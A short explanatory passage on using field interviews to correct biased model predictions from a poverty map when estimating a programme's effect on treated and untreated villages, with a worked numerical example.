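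A researcher who can afford some interviews can apply the correction for averages separately to treated and untreated villages to check whether the programme itself has biased the model's predictions. Suppose the map shows a gain of 4.0 points and interviewers visit 100 villages of each kind. If the predictions are 1.5 points too low in treated villages and 0.5 too low in the others, the corrected gain is 5.0. With the same error size as before, the 95% margin is about 2.5 points, half the margin from the interviews alone. If the programme had paid for tin roofs, the predictions would be too high in the treated villages, and the correction would lower the estimated gain.
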